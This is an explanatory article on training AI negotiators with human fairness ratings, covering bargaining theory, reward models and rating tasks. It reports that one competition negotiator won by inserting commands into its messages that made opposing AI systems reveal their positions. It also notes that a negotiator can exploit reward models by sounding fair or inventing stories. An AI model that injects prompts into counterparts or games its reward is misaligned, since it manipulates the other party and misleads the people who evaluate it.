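# Human Judgements of Fairness as a Training Signal for AI Negotiators

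## What a fair bargain is, and how a judgement becomes a reward

An AI negotiator is a computer system that makes offers, responds to the other side's offers, argues, and either agrees to a deal or walks away. Some negotiators play for themselves in games that researchers set up. Others act for a person, called the principal, and negotiate with a counterpart, who may be another person or another AI system.

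To train an AI negotiator to deal fairly, a developer needs a training signal, which is information a learning system uses to determine which behaviour to repeat. This signal can come from human raters. A rater, who may be the principal, the counterpart or an outsider reading the record, judges how fair a negotiation was, and the developer rewards the negotiator accordingly. Some researchers would rather define fairness with a formula or a set of rules, and others would let a language model do the judging. The choice between these methods depends on what people mean by a fair bargain, and on what happens to a judgement once a rater has given it.

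### Two prices for a bicycle

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $80. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side usually knows only its own. A side's gain is the difference between the agreed price and its reservation price. Whatever the price, the two gains add up to $40, which economists call the surplus. At a price of $60, each side gains $20. At $72, the seller gains $32 and the buyer $8. Both are better off at $72 than with no deal, so any complaint about that price concerns how it divides the surplus.

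The simplest standard is an equal split of the gains, which makes $60 the fair price. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, apply it to a used car with limits of $10,000 and $11,000, where the target is $10,500. They define the fair deal as the one in which the side that gains least gains as much as possible, which also covers bargains over several issues. For the bicycle, the smaller gain is $20 at the first price and $8 at the second.

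Under an equal split, keener buyers pay more for the same bicycle. If the buyer needed it badly and would pay up to $104, the $72 price that looked greedy earlier would divide the surplus exactly in half. Not everybody will call that fair, and nobody can tell from the price alone whether a deal splits the surplus equally.

The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reached $60 by a different argument. He asked what two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed of each other's preferences, should expect from a bargain. He assumed that they would not settle for one deal if another would make both better off, that they would gain equally in a symmetrical situation, and that removing options they would not have chosen would leave the result unchanged. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two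 gains. This Nash product is 20 × 20 = 400 at $60 and 32 × 8 = 256 at $72.

When money measures both sides' gains, as it does here, Nash's rule always gives each side the same profit. The two standards can differ when there is no common measure. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small goods, and the highest product of their gains is 60, with 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. If Jack kept his toy, the gains would be 8 and 6, which looks more even but lowers the product to 48. In Nash's theory, that apparent evenness has no meaning because Bill's and Jack's units of satisfaction have no common scale. Multiplying all of Bill's numbers by ten would not change which swap has the highest product.

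The rules also differ in how quickly their scores fall as the price moves away from the midpoint, which matters to a developer who turns one of them into a reward. At $64, the gains are $24 and $16. The Nash product is then 384, only 4% below its peak, while the smaller gain has dropped by 20%. Nash's solution also assumes that the two bargainers are equally skilled, so a developer needs a further argument to use it as the standard when a practised negotiator, human or artificial, faces someone who has never haggled.

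### Why people refuse money

Neither rule accounts for what the buyer will do when the seller asks $72. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for that. They assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. For two people, the value of a deal to one of them is:

value = own gain − α × (how far the other side is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

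The envy weight is α and the guilt weight is β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and always below 1. If a buyer with an envy weight of 0.5 pays $72, the buyer gains $8 and the seller gains $24 more than the buyer, so the deal is worth 8 − 0.5 × 24 = −4 to the buyer. Walking away is worth 0, because neither side gains anything and there is no inequality, so the buyer refuses the deal and gives up the $8.

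The same formula describes the seller. With a guilt weight of 0.25, the seller values $72 at 32 − 0.25 × 24 = 26 and $60 at 20, and still prefers the higher price. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the value of $72 falls to 17.6, and the seller prefers $60 even if the buyer would pay more. The seller's preference switches at a guilt weight of 0.5.

The evidence for refusals like the buyer's comes mostly from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, names a division of a fixed sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The bicycle sale becomes an ultimatum game if the seller can name only one price and the buyer can only accept or refuse it. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing.

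People do not play it that way. According to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders almost always accept. Acceptance drops as offers shrink and approaches zero quite quickly below 20%, the share of the surplus that the bicycle buyer gets at $72. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%.

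The pattern persists when the stakes are high, so small sums alone don't explain why people refuse offers. Fehr and Schmidt cite an Indonesian experiment in which the stake equalled three months' income, and 57% of offers still fell between 40 and 50% of the sum. The size of the sum does matter to some extent. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when it is larger, people offer a smaller share of it and reject fewer offers.

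Responders do refuse low offers, but why they refuse is less settled. One explanation is inequity aversion. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports another prominent theory, that low offers make people angry and therefore willing to punish the proposer. The two theories make the same prediction for most low offers, but differ when nobody is to blame for the inequality.

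Fehr and Schmidt derive a rough distribution of envy weights from how people usually behave in the game. Their figures give the following results for the bicycle.

| Buyer's envy weight | Share of buyers | Highest price this buyer accepts | Seller's expected gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | just under $80 | about $12 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $70 | $18 |
| 1 | 30% | $66.67 | $24 |
| 4 | 10% | $62.22 | $22.22 |

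The last column is the seller's gain multiplied by the share of buyers who would accept. A seller who cared only about money would ask $66.67, since a higher price would drive away too many buyers. At $72, seven buyers in ten would refuse, and the seller's expected gain would be $9.60.

These numbers are open to some doubt. Fehr and Schmidt chose them to match ultimatum experiments and call their test crude. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, later gathered 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The average envy weight was 0.467, close to the 0.5 of the example, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. But the buyer's decision at $72 changes at an envy weight of one third, which lies inside that interval. Around 40% of the raw envy estimates were zero or negative. Being behind hurt more than being ahead in only 57 of 140 pairs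 of estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed it would. The formula describes the average over many people reasonably well, but it is a weak predictor of what one particular buyer will find fair.

It also assumes that the fair point is equality. That is natural in a laboratory, where the players arrive as equals and chance assigns the roles, but offers change when players get their roles in other ways. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bought their roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits nearly vanished, and responders got about a third of the sum.

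Competition changes behaviour even more. In a market experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers bid for the agreement of a single responder. In all four countries where researchers ran the experiment, the responder was taking the whole surplus within five or six rounds. Similarly, if nine keen buyers compete for one bicycle, the price will climb towards $80. Fehr and Schmidt argue that no single bidder can prevent an unequal result, so even people who hate inequality try to benefit from it. People's acceptance of a price is therefore not proof that they think it fair.

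### Fair deals and fair dealing

The discussion so far has treated fairness as a property of the price, but people also judge how the two sides reached it. The seller might get $72 by answering every question truthfully and then declining to go lower, or $60 after inventing a rival buyer and a ten-minute deadline. The second sale has the fairer price but the worse conduct, so a rater asked only "Was this fair?" has to decide whether to judge the price or the conduct.

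Conduct matters even in a game without conversation. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that responders reject identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Suppose a shop assistant's till allows only $72 or $79, and the assistant picks $72. The buyer gets the same $8 as before, but would probably resent the assistant less than a seller who charged $72 when free to ask $60. A formula based only on the two gains cannot capture this difference.

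Fehr and Schmidt write that intentions matter, but that they left them out of the formula to keep it simple enough for games with many players. They point to an earlier model by the economist Matthew Rabin, which counts an action as fair when the intention behind it is kind, but works only for a restricted class of two-person games. The omission suits their purpose, but it is more serious when such a formula is used to train a negotiator, because a language model could treat a buyer badly mostly through what it says.

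### Loyalty to the principal

When a negotiator acts for somebody, fairness can conflict with that person's interests. Suppose the seller hands the sale to an AI system. Between $60 and $72, every dollar that the negotiator gains for its principal, the seller, is a dollar that the buyer loses. A seller who learns that the negotiator settled for $60 when it could have had $72 may feel badly served, and a buyer who paid $72 may feel cheated on learning that it could have settled for $60. Disclosing information raises the same conflict. The negotiator could reach an equal split most easily by revealing the seller's limit of $40, but few sellers would forgive it for doing so.

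The two duties overlap more than this suggests, because the principal earns nothing if the buyer refuses the offer. With the figures in the table, a purely self-interested seller would ask $66.67, so the fear of refusal alone closes nearly half of the gap between $72 and $60. This holds only if the buyer can work out how well the seller is doing. In the experiments behind the formula, the players knew one another's payoffs. But the bicycle buyer does not know the seller's $40 limit, so they cannot calculate that the seller is $24 ahead and may happily accept $72.

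It therefore matters who the rater is. A principal, a counterpart and an outside reader may each judge the same sale differently, even if all three are careful and have the same general idea of what is fair.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A developer who has chosen some raters and wants to train the seller's negotiator on their judgements would usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

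To turn judgements into a reward, developers first have the negotiator carry out the bicycle sale many times. Its replies vary from run to run, so the records differ. A rater reads two of them, say one that ended at $60 and one that ended at $72, and marks which one is fairer. Many developers prefer this method, called pairwise comparison, to scores out of ten, because one rater's seven may be another's five, while "this one is fairer" means much the same from any rater.

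No developer can afford to have people compare every negotiation that training will produce. So the developer trains a second system, the reward model, to predict what raters would have chosen. It takes the record of a negotiation as input and gives a single number, the reward, as output. The link between rewards and choices is a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If A and B are two negotiations with rewards r(A) and r(B), then

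probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is about 2.718. With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out rewards from raters' choices. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary numbers. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability the model gives to the rater's choice and adjusts the model to raise it. The adjustment is proportional to how far that probability falls short of 1. If the model gives the $60 sale a 50% chance and the rater picks it, the adjustment is 0.5. Once the model gives it 73%, another vote for it produces an adjustment of 0.27, and a vote for the $72 sale produces one of 0.73 in the opposite direction. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the $60 sale, the adjustments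 cancel out when its reward is about 1 higher than that of the $72 sale.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change none of them. The model can therefore rank the $60 sale above the $72 sale, but no point on its scale marks where fairness begins. It can also rank one swindle above another without showing that both are unfair. A small difference in reward may mean either that everybody found the choice close or that raters split into two camps with firm and opposite views.

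### From a reward model to a negotiator

In the reinforcement learning step, the negotiator bargains thousands more times, sometimes against people but more often against a simulated buyer. The reward model scores each finished sale, and the learning algorithm makes the messages in high-scoring sales more likely and those in low-scoring sales less likely. Suppose sales at $60 score 1, sales at $72 score 0, and the negotiator produces them equally often. The $60 sales score above the average of 0.5, so the algorithm reinforces everything the negotiator wrote in them. Because the algorithm has only one score for each conversation, it needs many sales to distinguish the sentences that affected the outcome from pleasantries.

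Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the negotiator's original behaviour:

quantity to maximise = average reward − λ × distance from the original negotiator

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure. In the bicycle case, the negotiator began with equal numbers of $60 and $72 sales, and the rewards differ by 1. With λ at 1, training ends with 73% of sales at $60, the same share as the raters who preferred that price. With λ at 0.5 it ends with 88%, and with λ at 0.1 the $72 sales almost disappear. A developer who chooses a small λ can therefore turn the preference of a modest majority of raters into something the negotiator does almost every time.

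The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people think. If raters compared only $60 with $72, the model may have learned that lower prices are fairer. Reinforcement learning will then push the price from $60 down to $40, where the seller gains nothing, and the model will score each cut as an improvement even though no rater approved such a sale. To prevent this, the developer has to include comparisons such as $48 against $60, or collect new ones as the negotiator's behaviour shifts. A negotiator that learns to sound considerate while still charging $72 also exploits the difference between the model's scores and people's judgements.

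The reward also has to account for loyalty to the principal. The developer can use a weighted sum of the principal's gain and the fairness score. Moving from $72 to $60 costs the seller $12 and raises the fairness score by 1, so the trained negotiator will prefer $60 only if the weighting makes a point of fairness worth more than $12. Fairness comparisons do not determine that weighting. Someone has to choose it, or ask raters which negotiator they would rather have working for them and accept whatever mix of motives shaped their answers.

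The reward in the reinforcement step need not come from people. Shea and Yu trained their car-selling negotiator on a reward computed from the two sides' gains, and used human raters only to evaluate the result.

### Choosing among finished versions

Developers can also use judgements in a simpler way, to choose between versions of a negotiator. A developer builds several versions, perhaps with different instructions or different amounts of training, has each of them sell the bicycle many times, and asks raters which dealt most fairly. The developer then uses the version the raters chose. This process needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and the judgements don't change any of the versions.

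Selection can only choose among existing versions of a negotiator. If four versions sell at average prices of $72, $69, $66 and $63, the best raters can do is choose the one that averages $63. Selection is also much less likely to produce a negotiator that exploits raters' mistakes, because the negotiator isn't adjusted thousands of times towards whatever the raters reward. It needs enough comparisons to tell the versions apart. With 100 independent comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points either way, so a 55% win rate is weak evidence that one version is better, whereas 73% is convincing. With 400 comparisons, the chance variation halves, and 55% starts to be meaningful evidence.

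Researchers often build a negotiator without training it on human judgements of fairness, then ask people to rate its fairness and publish the average. That rating may show how fair the negotiator seemed to those people, but it is not evidence that training on their judgements would have produced a fairer one, because the researchers did not test that.

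## How judgements of fairness are collected

An average fairness rating of 5.8 out of 7 is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were, what they saw and what question they answered. A negotiator trained on the buyer's ratings of the $72 bicycle sale could learn different behaviour from one trained on the ratings of a stranger who knew both sides' limits.

### Who judges

The principal knows best what the negotiator was supposed to achieve. A seller, for example, can report that the negotiator made a promise they would rather not keep, or gave away something they valued more than money. But the seller also benefits from hard bargaining, and so has a reason to call it fair.

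The counterpart dealt with the negotiator directly and can report pressure or rudeness that the principal never saw. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another about 120,000 times. The competition ranked negotiators on counterparts' ratings as well as gains and speed. The negotiator that claimed the most value did so by inserting commands into its messages that made opposing AI systems reveal their bargaining positions, and its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. Another negotiator, which prepared at length before each bargain, reached the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' ratings.

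Those counterparts were AI systems filling in a questionnaire. In a smaller part of the competition, 259 people bargained with the negotiators and answered the same questions. Their scores correlated with the AI scores at 0.54, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The two sets of scores therefore share about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared), so the AI ratings are a rough guide to how people would have answered.

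The competition used ratings to rank negotiators, not to train them. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes going further by varying a negotiator's warmth and dominance in small steps to find the setting that scores best on a weighted mix of gains and the counterpart's feelings about the bargain. The paper describes this method but does not use it to train a negotiator.

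A counterpart can judge only by what they know, and the bicycle buyer does not know the seller's limit. An outside rater can learn both sides' limits and has no money at stake. Each rater can also judge many negotiations, so developers who need thousands of comparisons tend to rely on outside raters. However, these raters did not have to pay the $72, and a deadline that rattled the buyer may seem harmless to someone who only reads about it.

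### What the rater sees

A rater who is told only that a bicycle sold for $72 can compare the price with what bicycles usually cost, but knows nothing else about the deal. The full transcript also shows how each side behaved, but not whether their claims were true. For example, a rater can't tell from the transcript whether the seller invented a rival buyer. Raters need both sides' reservation prices to see how the deal divided the surplus, and the facts behind the negotiator's claims to spot a lie.

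Disclosing the limits to raters has drawbacks too. It encourages them to split the difference, and if they all do, the developer could have used the equal-split formula without paying raters. It also gives raters information that neither side had. The seller's negotiator did not know that the buyer would pay up to $80, so it cannot have set out to take four-fifths of the surplus, but a rater who knows both limits may wrongly judge it greedy.

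An experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good argument for showing raters the transcript, and not only how much each side gained. In the experiment, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1, so some trades could benefit both sides. Players took turns proposing a trade, which the other two accepted or refused. Each person played two games and was paid the gains from one of them in real money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of a statistical program written for the game.

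In the three-colour version of the game, people captured 59% of the largest possible joint gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%, but they traded quite differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for and proposed more trades that would have lost it money, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted its offers. The statistical program asked for more chips than it offered and was often refused, but it still captured the most, between 74 and 80% across the versions of the game.

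Qian and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine how a negotiator bargains as well as what it earns. Their experiment supports this for models from 2024 playing against their own kind. It offers no evidence on how people would respond to generosity or greed from an AI system, because people played only with people. No one rated fairness or trained a negotiator on the players' choices. The researchers treat an even exchange of chips as consistent with fairness norms, but such an exchange can still split the gains unevenly. In one trade, a player gave nine red chips, worth 10 cents each to them, for nine blue chips worth 30 cents each, and gained $1.80. The number of chips exchanged doesn't show how much the other player gained. To judge fairness, a rater would need to know both players' private chip values as well as how they bargained.

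### Rating scales and the Subjective Value Inventory

A rating scale can record how strongly a rater feels, and using several scales can separate judgements of the price from judgements of the conduct. The negotiation competition used a questionnaire of this type, the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu developed for negotiations between people (*What do people value when they negotiate?*, 2006).

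Curhan and colleagues began by asking 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in two recent negotiations. Fairness made up only about 2.5% of the entries, but the people who listed it rated its importance at around 6 out of 7, compared with about 5.4 for the terms of the deal. Fifteen negotiation specialists then sorted examples of the answers into piles, and four groups emerged. The researchers wrote questions for each group and kept the best four in each. People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

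The table gives a question from each part, with results from 104 business students who had just negotiated a sale of recycling equipment.

| Feelings about | Sample question | Correlation with points won | Correlation with willingness to negotiate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms | "Did you feel like you forfeited or 'lost' in this negotiation?" | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Oneself | "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" | −0.06 | 0.31 |
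| The process | "Would you characterize the negotiation process as fair?" | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| The relationship | "Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)?" | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| All 16 questions | | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Only the first figure in the points column is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the students had a faint idea of how well they had done, and their other feelings hardly depended on their points. But those feelings did match established measures of fairness to some extent. The process questions correlated at 0.67 with a scale of procedural justice, and the questions about terms correlated at 0.62 with a scale of distributive justice, which concerns who gets what.

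The total score also predicted how students, near the end of the course, rated former counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Those who had felt better after negotiating gave their counterpart a higher rating, while the points they had won made no detectable difference. A later experiment in *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) found that people who felt better after a first negotiation also earned more in a second, after allowing for what they had earned in the first.

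This is good evidence that the questionnaire measures how people feel about a negotiation, but weaker support for using the total as a fairness score. Only three of the 16 questions substantially concern fairness: one about the balance between the two outcomes, one about accepted standards and one about the process. The others cover matters such as pride, trust and ease. A developer who trained on the total would mostly reward a negotiator for leaving its counterpart content, as the bicycle buyer can be at $72.

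To use scales in training, a developer fits a reward model to predict the score that a rater would give. Because some raters are more generous than others, the developer may first subtract each rater's usual score. A 5 from someone who usually gives 6 then counts as −1, and a 5 from someone who usually gives 3 counts as +2. The correction makes raters' scores comparable, but it discards one advantage of a scale over a comparison. Before the correction, a low score can mark a sale as unfair in itself, not just less fair than another.

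### Satisfaction at the campsite

Other researchers have asked many more people far fewer questions. For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected 1,030 written negotiations between 846 people playing campsite neighbours. Each pair divided three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers randomly ranked the three goods for each player, and each package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank, so the maximum score was 36. Players received $2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of 8.33 cents a point, up to $3. If either player walked away, both received the equivalent of 5 points.

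After negotiating, each player rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked the other player, both from 1 to 5. A player's own points correlated with satisfaction at 0.376 and with liking at 0.276, so points account for about 14% of the variation in satisfaction and 8% in liking. The two ratings correlated with each other at 0.70, so a developer who asks both questions gets much less than twice the information from asking one.

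Players were also slightly more satisfied when the other side scored more, with a correlation of 0.105. An envious player in Fehr and Schmidt's model would be less satisfied, but players in that model can see each other's payoffs. In the campsite negotiations, players' priorities were private, and some pairs could both do well because they wanted different things.

Chawla and colleagues noticed that some players were happy with a poor score because they found the other side's arguments justified. One wrote, "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood." Those reasons deserve some suspicion because the priorities were random and players had made up justifications for them before the negotiation began. An AI negotiator trained on satisfaction ratings could learn to invent moving stories about why it needs an item. The study used the ratings for analysis, not training, and neither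 of its two rating questions asked about fairness.

### Comparisons and votes

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem that some raters are more generous than others, but the wording of the question is just as important. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues recruited 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them which negotiation in each pair was better. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices, using a score for the buyer with three parts: the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the buyer brought down the asking price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit did, with 0.80 against 0.68 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5.

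Oh and colleagues then used the score as feedback for AI negotiators, both in their instructions and in further training. The human comparisons that shaped the negotiators' behaviour were therefore not comparisons of fairness. If the bicycle seller first asks $90 and the buyer gets exactly the bicycle they wanted, the score is about 1.6 at a final price of $72, 2.1 at $60 and 3 at $40, where the seller gains nothing. Because the score is a sum with fixed weights, it changes linearly with the price and could never peak at a middle price, even if every rater thought that price the best. A developer who wants comparisons of fairness has to ask raters for them and fit a model that can represent the answers.

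Votes are useful when a group has to settle on one version of a negotiator, or one rule for all its bargains. They record what most people chose, but the size of the majority is lost if the developer keeps only the winner. Suppose six raters in ten find the $60 sale fairer than the $72 sale. With all ten answers, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two rewards about 0.4 apart. With only the winner, the four dissenting answers are missing from the training data, so $60 wins every time and training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart.

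### Refusals for real money

When people are asked to accept or refuse an offer, they have to give something up to refuse it, so a refusal is more convincing evidence that they find the offer unfair than a low mark on a questionnaire.

The reason for a refusal is harder to determine. In one of the chip games, a player declined to trade three blue chips worth 30 cents each for two green ones worth 50 cents each, which would have gained them 10 cents. The player may have disliked the terms, hoped for a better offer or miscalculated. Qian and colleagues classed the refusal as a missed opportunity because no better offer followed, but that doesn't explain why the player refused. Acceptance is just as ambiguous, since a buyer who needs a bicycle may accept a price they resent.

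Refusals are easy to use in training, because a negotiator earns nothing when its offer is turned down and so learns to make such offers less often. It learns how much it can take before people refuse. With the buyers in Fehr and Schmidt's figures, a self-interested seller would learn to go down to $66.67 and no lower.

### Labels and written advice

A single score for a whole conversation does not show where it went wrong. If raters label each message, the developer can reward or penalise a particular one, such as a message in which the negotiator invents a rival buyer. Labelling each message works less well when the unfairness builds up slowly, for example through a dozen polite refusals to move on price.

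In the campsite negotiations, three of the researchers labelled 4,615 messages from 396 conversations with strategies such as small talk, empathy or playing down the other side's needs. One label covered appeals to fairness for personal benefit, such as "That would leave me with no water." On a trial set of ten conversations, their agreement about this label was 0.62, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For empathy it was 0.42, so low that they left that label out of their analysis. They also trained a language model to recognise the more reliable labels. A developer could use this model to label new conversations, but the researchers did not use the labels to train a negotiator.

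The developer has to decide which labels to reward. In conversations with more appeals to fairness, both sides tended to be less satisfied and to like each other less, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.20. This does not show that the appeals do harm, since people may protest because the negotiation is already going badly. An AI negotiator penalised for such messages could learn to accept unfair offers without objecting.

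Written advice can include a reason and an alternative, which a score cannot. A rater might write, "Tell the buyer that nobody else has asked about the bicycle." The developer can add this to the negotiator's instructions, or have someone rewrite the offending message and train the negotiator to imitate the new version. The entrants in the negotiation competition steered their negotiators only through written instructions, which they revised after seeing how practice bargains went. But advice is difficult to combine. If one rater recommends more openness and another warns against revealing the seller's limit, the developer can't average the two and has to choose.

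### A rating task for the $72 sale

A sound task for the bicycle sale would combine several of these formats and reveal information in stages. The one below is for outside raters and sets the $72 sale, in which the seller's negotiator was truthful but would not go lower, beside a $60 sale in which it invented a rival buyer and a ten-minute deadline. The researchers assign both limits themselves, so they can disclose them without betraying anyone's confidence. The instructions read:

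> You will read the messages from two sales of the same bicycle. In each, a seller's negotiator and a buyer agreed on a price. Please judge how fairly they dealt with each other. Do not judge who bargained more skilfully or whether you would have bought the bicycle. Your pay does not depend on your answers. If you cannot tell, say so.

In the first stage, raters see a description of the bicycle, every message and the price, but neither limit. They answer these questions about each sale:

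1. How fairly did the seller's negotiator treat the buyer during the conversation? (1 = very unfairly, 7 = very fairly)
2. How fairly did the buyer treat the seller's negotiator? (same scale)
3. Was any message unfair? If so, mark it and explain why in a sentence.

The second stage begins once raters have submitted those answers and can no longer change them:

> The seller of the bicycle would have accepted $40 and the buyer would have paid $80, but neither knew the other's limit. In the $72 sale the seller gained $32 and the buyer $8, while in the $60 sale each gained $20. Similar bicycles sell for about $65. Everything the seller's negotiator stated in the $72 sale was true. In the $60 sale, there was no other buyer and no deadline.

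4. How fair was each price? (−3 = very unfair to the buyer, 0 = fair to both, +3 = very unfair to the seller)
5. Now that you know which statements were true, how fairly did each seller's negotiator treat the buyer? (1 to 7, as before)
6. Which sale had the fairer price, which had the fairer conduct, and which was fairer overall? (the $72 sale, the $60 sale, or no difference)

Half of the raters read the $60 sale first, in case the order affects their answers. All raters receive the same statement about whether a person or an AI system wrote the messages and how the researchers will use the ratings. Raters can judge the price against the going price of $65, not only against the equal split.

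The overall choice in question 6 can train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the separate choices about price and conduct show the reasons for that choice. A fall in the $60 sale's score between questions 1 and 5 measures how much of the deception raters had missed. The best answer to question 4 is 0, the middle of the scale, so the developer should measure each answer's distance from 0 before averaging. If half of the raters answer −2 and half +2, the average distance is 2, but the average of the raw answers is 0, which looks like agreement that the price was fair.

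The buyer and the seller can answer a shorter version. The buyer rates the price and the conduct twice, before and after learning the seller's limit, and the difference shows how much the first rating depended on not knowing it. The seller reads the transcript and says whether they would let the same negotiator sell for them again.

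## The case for training directly on people's judgements

A developer who has the answers to a rating task like this one can use them as the negotiator's reward, or can define the reward another way and use the answers only to check the result. The first reason to train on the answers is that there is no agreed formula for fairness. The equal split, Nash's rule and Fehr and Schmidt's formula all have weaknesses, and a developer who builds any of them into a reward makes that choice for everybody who will deal with the negotiator. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, point out that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and propose training on the votes of the people affected instead.

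Fairness also depends on circumstances, such as what else a proposer in the ultimatum game could have offered or how the players got their roles. A formula accounts for these only if its designer thinks of each one and adds a term for it. Raters can consider them without being told to, and a buyer given a ten-minute deadline can report whether it was alarming or laughable.

People may also recognise unfair treatment that they could not have defined beforehand. Few buyers could say how much pressure is too much, but many would object if the seller's negotiator mentioned a rival buyer for the fourth time. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about an economic game. Nobody could ask players what a rule should do in every possible situation, but players can try two games and say which they would rather repeat.

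Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have trained four systems on similar human judgements. None of these systems negotiates, so each only partly supports the argument.

### A rule for sharing money, trained on votes

Koster and colleagues had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins, decided how many to put into a common fund, and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins a round. The other three each received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

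The researchers compared three well-known rules. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis of the division | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
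| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, which encouraged people to contribute but kept the rich player well ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the rich player did not. In the example, the rich player ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing.

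Koster and colleagues wanted to train a neural network to divide the fund in a way that players would vote for. Training it on live games would have taken too long and cost too much, so they first built virtual players, which were networks trained on earlier games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. A simpler model predicted the votes:

probability of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4(p(A) − p(B)))

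Here p is the sum of a player's payouts from the fund over the ten rounds, each divided by the coins the player received for that round. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with p in place of a learned reward. The researchers chose it because relative payouts had best predicted people's votes in pilot games.

The network then competed in simulated elections against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-written rules in a simulated tournament. Over 10,000 training steps, the learning algorithm adjusted the network to win more of the predicted votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added those games to their data and repeated the process.

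In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, and every player then voted for the rule they would rather play under again. Each rule's share of the votes set its chance of being used for a last set of paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | about 1,750 | 54% |
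| A rule trained on simulated players who cared only about their own return | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 219 | 63% |

The trained rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal groups. In groups where the poorer players received 2 or 4 coins, the trained rule won 47% of the votes, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

The trained rule also paid people largely according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half, a threshold nobody had written into it. The human referees did not find an equally popular rule, although they had all played the game before, they had practised for up to an hour, and they earned £2 for every vote. They gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. This is good evidence that people can prefer a rule that other people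 would not have devised. But the comparison was uneven, because the referees practised on only a few games and the network trained on millions.

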